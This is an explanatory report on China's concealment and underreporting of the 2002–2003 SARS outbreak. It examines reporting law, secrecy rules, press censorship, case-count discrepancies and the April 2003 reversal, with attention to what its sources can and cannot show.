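# China's concealment of the SARS outbreak in 2002 and 2003

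## The disease, and who had to report it to whom

Severe acute respiratory syndrome, or SARS, is an infectious and often deadly lung disease caused by a coronavirus. It first appeared in November 2002 in Guangdong, the southern Chinese province that borders Hong Kong, and by the following summer it had reached 29 countries and territories. Chinese health officials first noticed it in mid-December, and from late January 2003 at the latest until 20 April, Chinese authorities hid or understated its spread. On 20 April, the Ministry of Health admitted to roughly nine times as many cases in Beijing as it had the day before, and the health minister and the mayor of Beijing lost their posts. Until then, Chinese officials mostly spoke of "atypical pneumonia", a medical term for pneumonias that do not behave like the common bacterial kind.

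The virus enters through the nose, mouth or eyes after direct or indirect contact with a sick person. In the early months, hospital staff did not know it could enter through the eyes and wore masks that left their eyes uncovered. *Pains and Gains from China's Experiences with Emerging Epidemics* (Wei, Cai and colleagues, 2016) links this to the 1,002 infections among Chinese health workers, nearly 19% of all mainland cases. Its claim that isolation gowns solved the problem is probably too simple. The share was higher in some other places, with health workers making up 109 of Canada's 251 patients and 36 of Vietnam's 63. Doctors and nurses were most at risk when warnings were missing, and they also had to write the first reports.

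The World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015), based on data to the end of 2003, gives the final toll as 8,096 cases and 774 deaths worldwide. Mainland China had 5,327 of those cases and 349 of the deaths. Hong Kong had a third as many patients but 299 deaths. WHO gives no ages for the mainland patients, so its table is not enough to explain why 7% of them died, compared with 17% of patients in Hong Kong. Older accounts often give higher totals. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported 8,427 cases and 813 deaths in July 2003. Taiwan later removed 325 cases from its list, which accounts for most of the difference in cases.

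All these totals count "probable" cases. Under WHO's March 2003 definition, reprinted in the *Chronology* of Hong Kong's SARS Expert Committee, a suspect case was someone with a fever above 38°C, a respiratory symptom such as a cough, and either close contact with a SARS patient or recent travel to an affected area. A suspect case became probable if a chest X-ray showed pneumonia or respiratory distress syndrome. An unexplained death with matching autopsy findings also counted as probable.

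Most of the main dates below come from the chronology in Chan, Chen and Xu (2010), in *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*. The entries for 20 January and 11 February come from the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), a volume of papers from an American workshop.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2002 | The first known patient falls ill in Foshan, Guangdong |
| 20 January 2003 | Experts from the Ministry of Health arrive in Guangzhou, the provincial capital |
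| 11 February | Guangdong officials announce 305 cases at press conferences |
| 21 February | An infected traveller from Guangdong checks into the Metropole Hotel in Hong Kong, and the virus begins to spread worldwide |
| 12–13 March | WHO issues a global alert; China's health minister accepts a WHO mission |
| 2 April | WHO advises travellers to stay away from Hong Kong and Guangdong |
| 8 April | Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon, tells *Time* magazine that Beijing's figures are too low |
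| 20 April | The official count rises about ninefold; the health minister and Beijing's mayor lose their posts |
| 23 April | WHO issues a travel advisory for Beijing and Shanxi province |
| 23 May | WHO lifts its advisory for Hong Kong and Guangdong |
| 24 June | WHO lifts its advisory for Beijing |

### From the hospital ward to the ministry

The basic text of China's rules for reporting infectious disease was the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on the Prevention and Treatment of Infectious Diseases* (1989), which sorted 35 diseases into three classes. Class A was plague and cholera, Class B held 22 diseases, from measles to anthrax, and Class C held 11, including influenza. China's Ministry of Health set out the detailed procedure in the law's implementing rules, *中华人民共和国传染病防治法实施办法* (1991), which were still in force when SARS appeared.

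A doctor who saw a patient with a listed disease had to send a report card to the local anti-epidemic station, the public health office that tracked infections in a city or county. The time limit for plague and cholera was 6 hours in towns and 12 hours in the countryside. For most Class B diseases, it was 12 hours in towns and 24 hours in the countryside. Cards could be mailed in an envelope marked with a red cross.

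An outbreak called for a faster procedure. The station had to alert both the next station up and the health bureau of the local government, by the quickest means available, and the bureau had to tell that government at once. Word was supposed to climb in this way through the city to the province, whose health bureau then had six hours to inform the Ministry of Health in Beijing. (The army's hospitals answered to the army's own health department.)

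The ministry answered to the State Council, China's cabinet, headed by the premier. A vice-premier, Li Lanqing, was responsible for health, and the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, would normally have taken serious news to him. No public record shows when Zhang told him about SARS. According to the Institute of Medicine volume's chapter on Chinese politics, it is safe to assume that he did, but what happened next is unknown. The ministry was also WHO's counterpart in China. The International Health Regulations, the WHO treaty on disease reporting, then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not require the ministry to notify WHO of a new pneumonia.

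Routine statistics moved far more slowly than outbreak reports. Hospitals posted monthly totals to the county, which added them up for the prefecture, and so on up to the central government, according to *Surveillance systems for neglected tropical diseases*, a study of how China tracked the parasitic disease schistosomiasis. Some offices had computers by the 1990s, but *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014* (Zhou, Vong and colleagues, 2016) reports that the data still had to pass through every level until the end of 2003, and that this made outbreaks hard to spot early. Zhou and several of the co-authors worked at the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (the Chinese CDC), so this is close to an insider's view. The ministry ordinarily saw provincial totals that were weeks old, and a few dozen strange pneumonias in one city would have been hard to see in those totals even if someone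 had counted the cases.

Atypical pneumonia was not among the 35 diseases covered by the law, so local governments had no legal duty to report it, according to *Beyond pilotitis*, a study of digital health systems in China and Uganda. The outbreak procedure did not clearly apply either. The Ministry of Health's 1991 rules defined an outbreak as a sudden cluster of patients with the same infectious disease, and counted as patients only people who met the official diagnostic standards for diseases under the law. On a strict reading, a cluster of cases of an unidentified disease was therefore not an outbreak.

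Article 51, the provision that best fitted SARS, required local health bureaus to take measures immediately when they found an infection new to their area, and to report it to the local government "when necessary". This left the decision to report to local officials' judgment. The article set no deadline for reporting and did not mention the province or the ministry.

The ministry could have closed this gap itself, because the 1989 law allowed it to add diseases to Classes B and C by announcement. The law set no procedure for additions, a criticism made in the Institute of Medicine chapter, but the ministry did not need anyone's consent. China did not list SARS for daily reporting until mid-April 2003.

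The disease's absence from the list probably mattered less than it first appears, at least at the lower levels. It gave officials who preferred to wait a lawful reason for waiting, but it did not keep the ministry from learning of the outbreak. A doctor in Guangzhou who was treating a patient from Heyuan, another city in Guangdong, reported the case to the local station without any legal duty to do so, and the ministry's experts were in Guangzhou by 20 January.

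### Why the ministry could not give orders

A provincial health bureau followed the Ministry of Health in professional matters but depended on the provincial government for nearly everything else. The provincial government, as the Institute of Medicine chapter explains, decided the bureau's size, staff and budget. The ministry's instructions to the provinces were therefore mostly "guidance documents", which were less binding than documents from the provincial government. Whether a province followed the ministry's instructions depended on its *liangjie*, which the chapter translates as "acquiescence".

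If a governor wanted an outbreak kept quiet, the head of the health bureau could obey the reporting rules only by bypassing the governor, who controlled his budget and staff. The ministry could send experts and advice, but it could not replace him.

Only the Chinese CDC, the national centre in Beijing, could legally hold samples of the virus, yet it had to negotiate with local disease-control centres to get any. A senior health official conceded that the ministry had to negotiate with other ministries and departments before anything could happen. Political scientists call this pattern "fragmented authoritarianism", in which authority below the very top is split among bodies that must bargain with one another.

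Although the ministry had no say over what the provinces did, provincial governments needed its authorisation before they could announce an epidemic, which gave it a say over what the public learned.

### The party above the government

Each level of Chinese government has a Communist Party committee that ranks above it. A province's governor runs the administration but ranks below the provincial party secretary, and usually serves as the secretary's deputy on the committee. Cities and counties have the same arrangement. Beijing is a city with the rank of a province, so its mayor is equivalent to a governor and also ranks below a party secretary. Party and state officials at all these levels are called cadres, and their superiors appoint and promote them.

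At the national level, the State Council ranks below the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party that takes the most important decisions. The premier heads the State Council and also sits on the Standing Committee. The party's general secretary leads the Standing Committee, but only as first among equals. The Institute of Medicine chapter describes a collective leadership that works by consensus and is therefore slow. The Standing Committee is part of the wider Politburo, which is itself part of the Central Committee, a body with roughly 200 full members.

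Zhang Wenkang was an ordinary member of the Central Committee, while the party secretaries of Guangdong and Beijing, the two places where the epidemic mattered most, both sat in the Politburo. A minister who wanted to overrule either of them would have needed the support of someone above them. The chapter argues more generally that in this system only a higher authority can break a deadlock between bodies that cannot command each other. Lower officials learn to pass hard questions upward, so top leaders receive too many of them. Public health counted for less than economic growth and tended to be dealt with later.

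Officials in one part of this structure could therefore know about a disease while those in another did not. According to Chan and colleagues, the Guangdong government notified the central government on 8 February 2003. If so, it did this nearly three weeks after the ministry's own experts had arrived in Guangzhou. Presumably the health offices had first passed the news along their own line, and the provincial leadership informed the central leadership separately, when it was ready.

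### Concealment, underreporting and delay

Accounts of these months often use "concealment", "underreporting" and "delay" interchangeably. In the rest of this report, concealment means knowingly withholding information. Underreporting means giving a figure that is too low, and delay means reporting late, whatever the reason in either case.

A hospital that reports its probable cases but not its suspected ones is underreporting, perhaps in good faith. A station chief who waits for a laboratory result before telephoning the health bureau is reporting late. An official who knows the higher number but gives WHO the lower one is concealing cases as well as underreporting them.

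Concealment, unlike the other two, is a claim about what somebody knew, so proving it requires evidence of who had which figure and when. The ninefold jump in reported cases on 20 April establishes underreporting, but it does not show where the cases were lost on the way up, or whether the person who signed the lower figure knew it was wrong. Reports passed through half a dozen offices between a hospital ward and the cabinet, so one official could falsify a number and the next could pass it on believing it.

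The penalties in Article 71 of the Chinese Ministry of Health's 1991 rules did not depend on whether medical staff had meant to hide anything. Staff who failed to report a case, left cases out or reported late were all to be ordered to correct the matter, and could be disciplined by their employer or its superiors. A doctor in private practice who ignored the order could be fined up to 500 yuan, or up to 2,000 if the disease spread.

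## Guangdong's silence, November 2002 to February 2003

Nobody in Guangdong could have concealed SARS in November 2002, because nobody had recognised it. The first known patient, a 45-year-old administrator and village leader in Foshan, fell ill on 16 November. By 4 December, his wife, an aunt who had visited him in hospital, and the aunt's husband and daughter were also ill. *Epidemiologic Clues to SARS Origin in China* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2004) describes this family from a search through past cases, so the dates show when the epidemic began, not when officials learned of it. The paper is the fullest account of the province's cases, but it is not independent, because the team used the records of Guangdong's own disease-control centre and included its staff, along with a WHO official.

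The first cluster to alarm doctors was in Heyuan. A 34-year-old chef who worked in Shenzhen, on the Hong Kong border, fell ill on 10 December and went home to Heyuan for treatment. Two days after admitting him, the local hospital transferred him to Guangzhou. He infected a colleague, six health workers in Heyuan and the doctor who rode with him in the ambulance. All seven medical staff fell ill between 24 and 28 December.

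A team of health experts went to Heyuan on 2 January and correctly concluded that a virus was the cause. The provincial disease-control centre then looked further and found clusters in six more cities, including Foshan, Zhongshan and Guangzhou. In February, the Chinese CDC's chief virologist wrongly blamed chlamydia, a kind of bacterium.

Doctors in Zhongshan, about 90 km from Guangzhou, recognised a cluster of 28 cases between 26 December and 20 January. Thirteen of the patients were health workers. The ministry's experts reached Guangzhou on 20 January, the day a new provincial government took office. The new government ordered an investigation at about that time, and a joint team from the ministry and the province carried it out in Zhongshan.

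### The unopened report

The joint team's report reached the provincial health bureau on 27 January, according to the Institute of Medicine chapter. Hong Kong's SARS Expert Committee, in its *Summary Report*, dates the report to 23 January. Both dates could be right if the team finished its work on the 23rd and the bureau received the report four days later.

The report was marked "top secret", in line with a rule that treated any epidemic as a state secret until the Ministry of Health announced it. Only top provincial health officials could open it, and for three days none of them was available. Once someone had read it, the bureau sent a bulletin to hospitals across the province. By then it was almost Chinese New Year (1 February), most health workers were on holiday, and few noticed the bulletin.

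The report's secrecy is well established, but the story that it lay unopened for three days, though plausible, rests on a single reporter's sources. The Institute of Medicine chapter relies on John Pomfret, the *Washington Post*'s China correspondent, for this detail. ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS* quotes his article and attributes the story to his unnamed medical informants. *Time* magazine gave a somewhat different account, in which top party officials in the province received an envelope marked *neibu* ("internal") from the health bureau. This may have been a second document or a muddled version of the first. The Hong Kong committee confirms that the report existed and that few people saw it, but not that it lay unopened.

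Opening the report sooner might not have helped much. According to the Institute of Medicine chapter, it neither mentioned that the disease seemed considerably contagious nor called for strict precautions. These omissions are hard to understand, given that nearly half the Zhongshan patients were hospital staff.

Even so, the delay came just as cases were about to rise suddenly. On 31 January, a hospital in Guangzhou admitted a seafood merchant who had been in Zhongshan earlier that month. He stayed for 18 hours and infected more than 30 staff. The next day, he infected the driver, two doctors and two nurses who moved him to another hospital, and 20 more medical workers fell ill over the following eight days. Nineteen of his relatives also fell ill. Xu and colleagues could not fully explain the sudden rise in cases at the start of February, but they noted that it coincided with the admission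 of one highly infectious patient who infected staff at three Guangzhou hospitals.

The report's contents probably did more harm than the three-day delay. A clear warning on 28 January to isolate such patients and protect staff could have reached the merchant's doctors in time, but one that did not say the disease was contagious would probably have made little difference on any day.

### How the news got out

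People near the first clusters knew something was wrong well before any official told them. Panic buying of medicines began in Heyuan in early January, according to *The Impacts on Health, Society, and Economy of SARS and H7N9 Outbreaks*. The panic buying reached Zhongshan about two weeks later and then spread across the province, roughly following the path of the disease. The most popular purchase was *banlangen*, a herbal remedy made from isatis root.

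On 8 February, people in Guangzhou began texting each other about a "deadly flu". By that evening, local websites were mentioning bird flu and anthrax. The authorities responded on 10 February with a circular in the local media that acknowledged the disease and advised people to air their rooms, disinfect them with vinegar fumes and wash their hands often. Residents of Guangzhou and other cities then bought up the antibiotics and flu medicine in pharmacies. Vinegar also sold out in some cities, partly because of the official advice.

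The rumour spread abroad the same day. In *Pneumonia*, a post on the disease-alert mailing list ProMED-mail, Cunnion and Soo (2003) passed on an e-mail from someone who knew a person in Guangzhou through a teachers' chat room. That person had said hospitals there had closed and people were dying. Stephen Cunnion, a doctor, had searched the list's archives for reports of this and found none.

At press conferences on 11 February, provincial health officials announced 305 cases of atypical pneumonia and five deaths, admitted that no drug worked against the disease, and described the outbreak as only tentatively contained. Guangzhou's city government was much less candid. It announced the same day that the illness was "comprehensively" under effective control, and a vice-mayor said that "no extraordinary measures are needed", as Chan and colleagues record. On 14 February, the Ministry of Health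 told WHO that the disease was under control in Guangdong.

The Institute of Medicine chapter argues that the text messages forced the province to go public. The timing supports this, since the circular appeared two days after the messages began and the press conferences three days after. But Guangdong had already ordered its hospitals to report cases on 3 February, and it notified the central government on 8 February, so part of the official response began before the panic. The rumours probably determined when the province went public, and perhaps whether it did.

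The announcement calmed people, and they became less careful. Newspapers could cover the disease for less than two weeks before the provincial propaganda bureau stopped them again on 23 February. Officials released no new provincial total until 26 March, when they reported 792 cases and 31 deaths up to 28 February.

### How many people were ill

Xu and colleagues sorted 1,406 of Guangdong's 1,454 patients by the month they fell ill, and counted three in November, 19 in December, 173 in January, 718 in February, 319 in March and 174 in April. The running totals give a rough check on what officials knew and announced at each point.

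| Date | What officials did or announced | Patients already ill, from later data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Experts visit Heyuan; no public statement | About 22 |
| 27 January | The health bureau receives the secret report; no public statement | Fewer than 195 |
| 11 February | 305 cases and 5 deaths, up to 9 February | Roughly 450 to 650 by 9 February |
| 26 March | 792 cases and 31 deaths, up to 28 February | 913 by 28 February; about 1,180 by 26 March |

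The range for 11 February is an estimate. By the end of January, 195 people had fallen ill, and new cases peaked at about 55 a day at the end of the first week of February. If an average of 30 to 50 people fell ill each day from 1 to 9 February, the total by 9 February was between 465 and 645, and the province announced about half to two-thirds of the true number.

That gap does not show that anyone lied. Patients rarely see a doctor on the day they fall ill, and the province's case definition added to the delay because a patient with no known link to another case counted only after failing to respond to antibiotics within 72 hours. If patients took five days on average to enter the statistics, officials on 9 February could have known of about 320 to 400 cases. The figure of 305 is slightly below that, but hospitals had been under orders to report for only six days, so it was probably close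 to an honest count.

The death count was more misleading. On 11 February, the disease looked less than half as deadly as it was. Five deaths among 305 patients is 1.6%, but most of those patients had only just fallen ill, and some would die later. Thirty-one deaths among 792 patients is 3.9%, almost the same as the 3.8% that Xu and colleagues found for the whole epidemic up to the end of April. *Pneumonia causes panic in Guangdong province* (Rosling and Rosling, 2003), published in the *BMJ* on 22 February, reported eight deaths and described an "epidemic of rumours" about an illness that had "turned out to have relatively slight medical impact".

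The claim of control was premature, but it had some basis. *SARS pandemic exposure impaired early childhood development in China*, a much later study, puts Guangdong's peak at around 8 February, the day the text messages started, and new cases fell sharply over the following week. But nobody could have been sure of that on 11 February, when the peak was a few days old at most and more than half of Guangdong's patients had yet to fall ill.

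On 26 March, officials reported 792 cases up to the end of February. Xu and colleagues later counted 913 for the same period, a gap that later searches of hospital records might explain. The delay mattered more, because about 270 more people had fallen ill by 26 March if cases were spread evenly over the month.

These comparisons are all approximate. Doctors diagnosed patients from symptoms and X-rays without laboratory confirmation, so some of them probably had other illnesses. Cases from before February come from later searches, and some early patients may have kept quiet for fear of prosecution over the trade in wild animals. The Institute of Medicine chapter, citing Pomfret, reports that health workers made up nearly half of "Guangzhou's 900 cases" by the end of February. That does not fit the later data in Xu and colleagues' table, where the share for the whole province up to then is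 28%.

### The quality of Guangdong's control work

While the public heard little, Guangdong's health staff were building a better system for tracking cases than the national one. From 3 February, every hospital had to telephone the local disease-control centre as soon as it found a case of atypical pneumonia. The centre forwarded the report electronically to the provincial centre the same day. District staff were then supposed to interview each patient within 24 hours and list their contacts. Atypical pneumonia was still not on the national list of reportable diseases, so Guangdong's order shows that a province could require reporting on its own initiative.

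Guidance for hospitals on admission, treatment and infection control followed on 9 February. Measures that month included strict isolation of patients, protective equipment for staff and a ban on visitors. Health workers' share of new cases fell from 32% in January to 27% in February, 18% in March and 17% in April.

It is less clear how much of the epidemic's decline these measures explain. Xu and colleagues think they probably explain it. Breiman, Evans and colleagues (2003), in *Role of China in the Quest to Define and Control Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, agree about the hospitals but doubt that hospital rules could have reduced infections in the wider community. They think that getting patients into hospital sooner probably helped a good deal, and that many people may have caught the virus without noticing and become immune. Contact tracing was weaker in practice than on paper.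 The share of patients who were not health workers and had no known contact with a case rose from 58% in February to 74% in April, and detailed interview data survive for only 45% of patients.

In April, China let a WHO team into Guangdong. Four experts led by John MacKenzie, an Australian, were there from 3 April and visited Foshan and Guangzhou, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003). Their interim report called Guangdong's reporting system "an excellent model that all provinces should follow", as quoted in UN News' *SARS contained in Guangdong, China, but rural areas need better monitoring*. The team was confident that hospitals would detect virtually all probable cases that came to them but saw an urgent need for better rural surveillance, according to CIDRAP's *WHO official says SARS has peaked outside China*.

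The team's praise should be discounted somewhat, because it stayed for only about a week and saw a system that was two months old. CCTV (2003), the state broadcaster, reported that team member Meirion Evans was confident that Guangdong had picked up all its SARS cases and reported them in time. At best, this was true from February onwards. But Evans and his colleague James Maguire were not simply flattering their hosts. Both co-wrote the article by Breiman and colleagues, published that September, which complained of institutional interference with science in China and warned that delay there had led to disastrous consequences abroad.

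The province was much slower to introduce measures that depended on the public. It began public announcements about personal protection and seeking prompt treatment only on 27 March, the day after it released the new figures and nearly seven weeks after doctors had received their instructions. It also introduced compulsory home quarantine for contacts that day. Hospital treatment for SARS became free only on 30 April, so cost may have kept some patients at home until then. The secrecy weakened Guangdong's own control work, since people who had heard that the disease was under control had little reason to hurry to a doctor.

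### The price of not warning others

The virus had spread beyond Guangdong before the report was written. A 26-year-old driver for a wild-animal dealer fell ill on 8 January, went home to Guangxi, to the west, and infected several relatives. But because the report was secret, Guangdong's health officials could not discuss its findings with other provinces or with Hong Kong.

The health ministry told WHO and the provincial health bureaus about the outbreak around 7 February, according to the Institute of Medicine chapter, although WHO dates its first official report to 11 February. Little of this information reached hospitals. When the 301 Hospital, a military hospital in Beijing, admitted northern China's first SARS patient on 2 March, the doctors in charge knew little about the disease. A hospital in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, received that region's first patient around 20 March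 and did not diagnose him correctly until early April. The Chinese CDC sent hospitals nationwide a bulletin on preventing the spread of the disease only on 3 April, almost two months after Guangdong had given its own hospitals such guidance.

The public in Beijing had even less information. Most of the coverage they saw treated Guangdong's outbreak as a human-interest story about panicking southerners, according to Nieman Reports' *Medical Reporting*. Infected travellers brought the virus to Beijing several times, and *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome, Beijing, 2003* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2004) dates the start of the city's outbreak to 5 March. It grew to 2,521 probable cases, far more than Guangdong had.

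Hong Kong knew of the outbreak next door but had few details. On 10 February, its health secretary, Yeoh Eng-kiong, said that his department had contacted the Guangdong authorities, and he urged people not to be unduly concerned. The next day, the body that ran the public hospitals set up a working group to monitor atypical pneumonia. The SARS Expert Committee records that Hong Kong's Department of Health decided it would not be appropriate to send its own fact-finding team to the mainland. Hong Kong therefore bears some of the responsibility, because it had ten days' public notice and did not press hard for details.

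On 21 February, a doctor from Guangzhou who had treated SARS patients checked into the Metropole Hotel. He worked at the hospital that had admitted the seafood merchant three weeks earlier. At the hotel, he infected local residents and travellers, who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore, Canada and Taiwan. Walgate reports in *Guangdong doctor linked to SARS outbreak* that Margaret Chan, Hong Kong's health director, later named him as the apparent source of the international outbreak.

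More openness from Guangdong might not have stopped him from travelling, since he had treated patients himself and the outbreak had been public knowledge for ten days. It would have mattered more to the hospitals that received him and the people he infected. By 21 February, Guangdong had a working case definition, 12 days' experience with its infection-control rules, and evidence from Heyuan, Zhongshan and Guangzhou that a single patient could infect a whole ward. Hong Kong's doctors had to learn this from their own patients, and on 11 March Hong Kong reported to WHO an outbreak at the Prince of Wales, one of its main hospitals.

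## Secrecy law and press control

When Hong Kong officials tried to confirm reports of a new pneumonia in 2003, a Guangdong health official told them that infectious diseases were a state secret by law, according to Human Rights in China's *State Secrets* (2007). The compilation also reprints many of the secrecy rules, which only partly support the official's claim.

### What counted as secret

The State Secrets Law of 1988 defined a state secret as a matter of national security or national interest that only a limited number of people could know for a set time. The law classified these matters as "secret", "highly secret" or "top secret". Ministries and the national secrecy bureau then drew up detailed lists for each ministry's field. The Ministry of Health's list dates from 23 January 1996.

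One article of that list classified any outbreak of a Class A disease (plague or cholera) as "highly secret" until the ministry or a body it had authorised announced it. The same applied to case numbers when viral hepatitis, epidemic haemorrhagic fever "and the like" (*deng* in Chinese) broke out across a prefecture or a larger area. The English translation has "other hemorrhagic diseases", which would exclude pneumonia, but the Chinese wording is looser.

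Atypical pneumonia was not in Class A, so the article could cover it only under the phrase "and the like". An official could have argued that it did in late January, when the disease had appeared in seven cities. The Institute of Medicine chapter interprets the rule more broadly, as covering any occurrence of an infectious disease. The essay on ChinaFile limits it to "highest level" diseases, which is closer to the text. But Human Rights in China printed only selected provisions, and another article may have been broader.

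The 1996 list may no longer have been in force. Chinese officials reportedly told the United Nations Development Programme that it had lapsed in 2001, but Human Rights in China could not confirm this. If it had lapsed, the Guangdong official was citing an expired rule, perhaps without knowing it.

An office that was unsure whether a matter was secret had to protect it at the secrecy level it proposed until it received a ruling. The law's 1990 implementing measures extended secrecy to information whose release would affect "social stability". Human Rights in China reads them as allowing officials to classify information after someone had disclosed it. Offices could also mark papers *neibu* ("internal"), which meant that they were not state secrets but that staff could not pass them on without permission. Each office decided what to mark, and courts have convicted people of secrecy offences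 for holding or sharing such papers.

A doctor would have struggled to find out what counted as a state secret, because the 1996 list appeared in a compendium that only secrecy staff were supposed to have. The danger of disclosure was clearer from the case of the activist Wan Yanhai. In August 2002, three months before the first known SARS patient fell ill, he posted a government report on the spread of AIDS in Henan province online, and he spent a month in custody on state secrets charges.

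The "top secret" mark on the Zhongshan report is harder to explain, since the 1996 list put epidemics one level lower. The only "top secret" item that Human Rights in China prints from the list is the medical records of Chinese leaders and visiting heads of state. Either someone classified the report more strictly than the list required, or journalists used "top secret" loosely. The level mattered because only approved people could read a top-secret document, only designated staff could carry it, and nobody could copy or excerpt it without approval from the office that had classified it or a higher one.

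### The law on infectious diseases

Article 23 of the 1989 law on infectious diseases required provincial governments to publish accurate information about epidemics promptly, but only after the Ministry of Health had authorised them to do so.

The same law forbade officials and health workers to conceal an epidemic or report it falsely. This ban protected superiors, who needed accurate reports, while Article 23 and the secrecy rules restricted what the public could hear. A station chief could obey both sets of rules by reporting every case to the health bureau and telling his neighbours nothing. Because atypical pneumonia was not on the law's list, it was unclear how far the ban on concealment applied to it.

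The penalties also made silence safer for anyone unsure of the rules. Failing to report a case brought discipline at work or, for private doctors, a modest fine. Disclosing a state secret, even through negligence, could lead to criminal charges if the circumstances were serious.

### Who could say what on 1 February 2003

Officials had not yet made the outbreak public when a seafood merchant who infected dozens of hospital staff changed hospitals in Guangzhou on 1 February 2003.

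A doctor on the merchant's ward could telephone the local anti-epidemic station and warn colleagues about the patient. He could probably also describe the case to a doctor at another hospital, since the 1996 list covered case numbers for large outbreaks, not individual patients. Sending the province's case numbers to a friend in Hong Kong would have been much riskier. If the numbers were secret, the law barred him from disclosing them in private letters or conversations, and illegally providing secrets to people outside the mainland was a separate crime.

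A 1992 regulation on secrecy in news publishing required hospital staff to get their employer's permission before giving a newspaper information about the hospital's work, or any information that might be secret. They also needed approval before giving foreign media material on politics, science or several other subjects.

A journalist could ask the health bureau about the story but could not safely print its unpublished figures. Under the 1992 regulation, officials vetting an article had to meet the newspaper's deadline or explain why they could not. If the two sides disagreed about whether something was secret, a secrecy bureau and the department in charge decided together. A newspaper that got this wrong could lose the issue or be shut down. According to Human Rights in China, Chinese journalists routinely ignored these procedures when a subject was not sensitive, but few would have seen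 an unexplained epidemic that way.

The head of the provincial health bureau could inform the governor and the ministry, but he needed the ministry's authorisation to announce the outbreak, which he could have requested that day. The State Secrets Law also allowed secrets to be shared with foreign partners with prior approval, so secrecy did not rule out telling WHO. A select committee of the Hong Kong Legislative Council later found that the bureau had attached the investigation report to a notice dated 23 January. The bureau did not send the notice to WHO or Hong Kong's health authorities.

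The bureau may also have been able to declassify the report. The law gave that power to the office that had classified a document and to the offices above it, and required them to use it without delay once secrecy was no longer needed. If the ministry rather than the bureau had classified the report, the bureau could have asked the ministry to declassify it.

### What newspapers were allowed to print

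The first local news stories appeared in early January. On 3 January, the website of Guangdong's *Yangcheng Evening News* reported panic buying of antibiotics in Heyuan. Six days later, it ran the headline "The Appearance of an Unknown Virus in Heyuan is a Rumor", although experts had already blamed a virus. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that monitors human rights in the country, lists both headlines in its paper *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak*. Newspapers said almost nothing more until the official announcements of 10 and 11 February.

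Newspapers covered the February press conferences, so the Commission is wrong to claim that the authorities allowed reporting only once people were dying in Hong Kong. Its own notes cite an article of 15 February about the government and the media. The provincial propaganda bureau stopped the coverage on 23 February, after some newspapers began to question how the government had handled the outbreak.

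The ban lasted through the National People's Congress meeting in March. Chinese media could not report WHO's global warning that month either, although the news spread by mobile phone, e-mail and the internet. One survey cited in the Institute of Medicine chapter found that 40.9% of urban residents had heard of the disease through unofficial channels. Censors also blocked most websites and forums that mentioned SARS, according to the ChinaFile essay. Journalists interviewed for the essay said they had to wait for a "red top advisory", a party instruction on whether and how to cover a sensitive story.

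WHO used the Global Public Health Information Network to search news wires and online discussions for signs of disease. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China argues that censorship of Chinese reports made the network less effective. This is plausible, but the Commission's paper does not show which warnings the network missed.

### Punishments after the April reversal

Most of the punishments with a known date came to light after 20 April, when the government had begun to admit the true scale of the epidemic. The table gives the date of the earliest report or notice the Commission cites, so some events may have happened earlier.

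| Date reported or issued | Action |
|---|---|
| 23 April | Beijing authorities arrest a person for sending messages about an undiagnosed contagious disease in the city |
| 29 April | Two editors at Xinhua, the state news agency, lose their jobs for publishing a document about SARS |
| 3 May | A Shanghai government group bans "harmful or false information" online |
| 4 May | A former provincial propaganda official replaces the editor-in-chief of *Southern Weekend*, a newspaper known for covering sensitive subjects |
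| 15 May | Censors black out a CNN interview critical of the government's response |
| June | Censors block distribution of an issue of the magazine *Caijing* that discusses the government's response |
| 2 July | The Propaganda Department tells at least one television station not to invite academics to discuss the response |

According to the *People's Daily*, the authorities made the arrest in Beijing on the grounds that the city had never had any "mysterious illness". The newspaper printed this three days after the city had admitted to hundreds of SARS cases. The evidence that censors stopped *Caijing* is weaker, because the magazine's editors reportedly blamed logistics. When the Commission's staff tried to ask about this on Chinese internet forums, the forums blocked their questions.

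The new editor of *Southern Weekend*, Zhang Dongming, had directed news media at Guangdong's propaganda department. Some observers in China thought he was partly responsible for the original cover-up, which the newspaper might otherwise have investigated.

Other penalties had little to do with the press. Human Rights Watch criticised arrests over text messages, threats to execute people who spread SARS intentionally, and the jailing of a doctor who accidentally infected his family, but welcomed the dismissal of more than 100 health officials for underreporting cases. The legal scholar Jacques deLisle notes that some of the criminal sanctions had obvious public health reasons and others did not. In *Atypical Pneumonia and Ambivalent Law and Politics* (2004), he argues that the crisis brought calls for more openness but also taught China's leaders more authoritarian lessons.

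In May 2003, Chinese authorities sought accurate information from officials while still trying to control what the public read. A government notice on 13 May required departments to report unknown infectious diseases to the Ministry of Health. That month, several provinces and cities also threatened to prosecute internet users who "spread rumors" about SARS.

### How much the law explains

Human Rights in China, which campaigns against the secrecy system, calls the culture of secrecy a "defining factor" in the failure over SARS, though it accepts that there were many others. It also argues that uncertainty about what was secret slowed the response considerably. The Hong Kong exchange is its most direct evidence that the rules affected an official's actions. The Zhongshan report, which few people could read, is another strong example.

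Between January and 20 April 2003, the authorities went from silence to press conferences, then to a news blackout, and finally to admitting the scale of the outbreak. The law does not explain these changes, because the State Secrets Law and the 1989 disease law stayed the same throughout and were amended only later. Listing SARS under the disease law in mid-April strengthened the duty to report cases but did not lift the restrictions on announcing them.

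The ban of 23 February is especially hard to attribute to secrecy law. Guangdong had already announced the disease and its case numbers, so they were no longer secret under the 1996 list. The propaganda bureau barred newspapers from writing about them through a party order, which did not depend on a secrecy classification.

The law kept outbreaks secret by default and determined who could disclose them. A doctor in Guangzhou could not safely do so, and a provincial government was supposed to wait for the ministry. The ministry could legally publish information about the outbreak as soon as it learned of it in January. But it may not have felt free to do so, since it was politically weak and would probably have wanted the State Council's approval first. Changing the secrecy rules alone would not have removed such a political obstacle.

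Some doctors accepted the reasoning behind the rules. A Shanghai epidemic specialist quoted in the ChinaFile essay said that social stability was the main concern and keeping a few deaths secret was "worth it".

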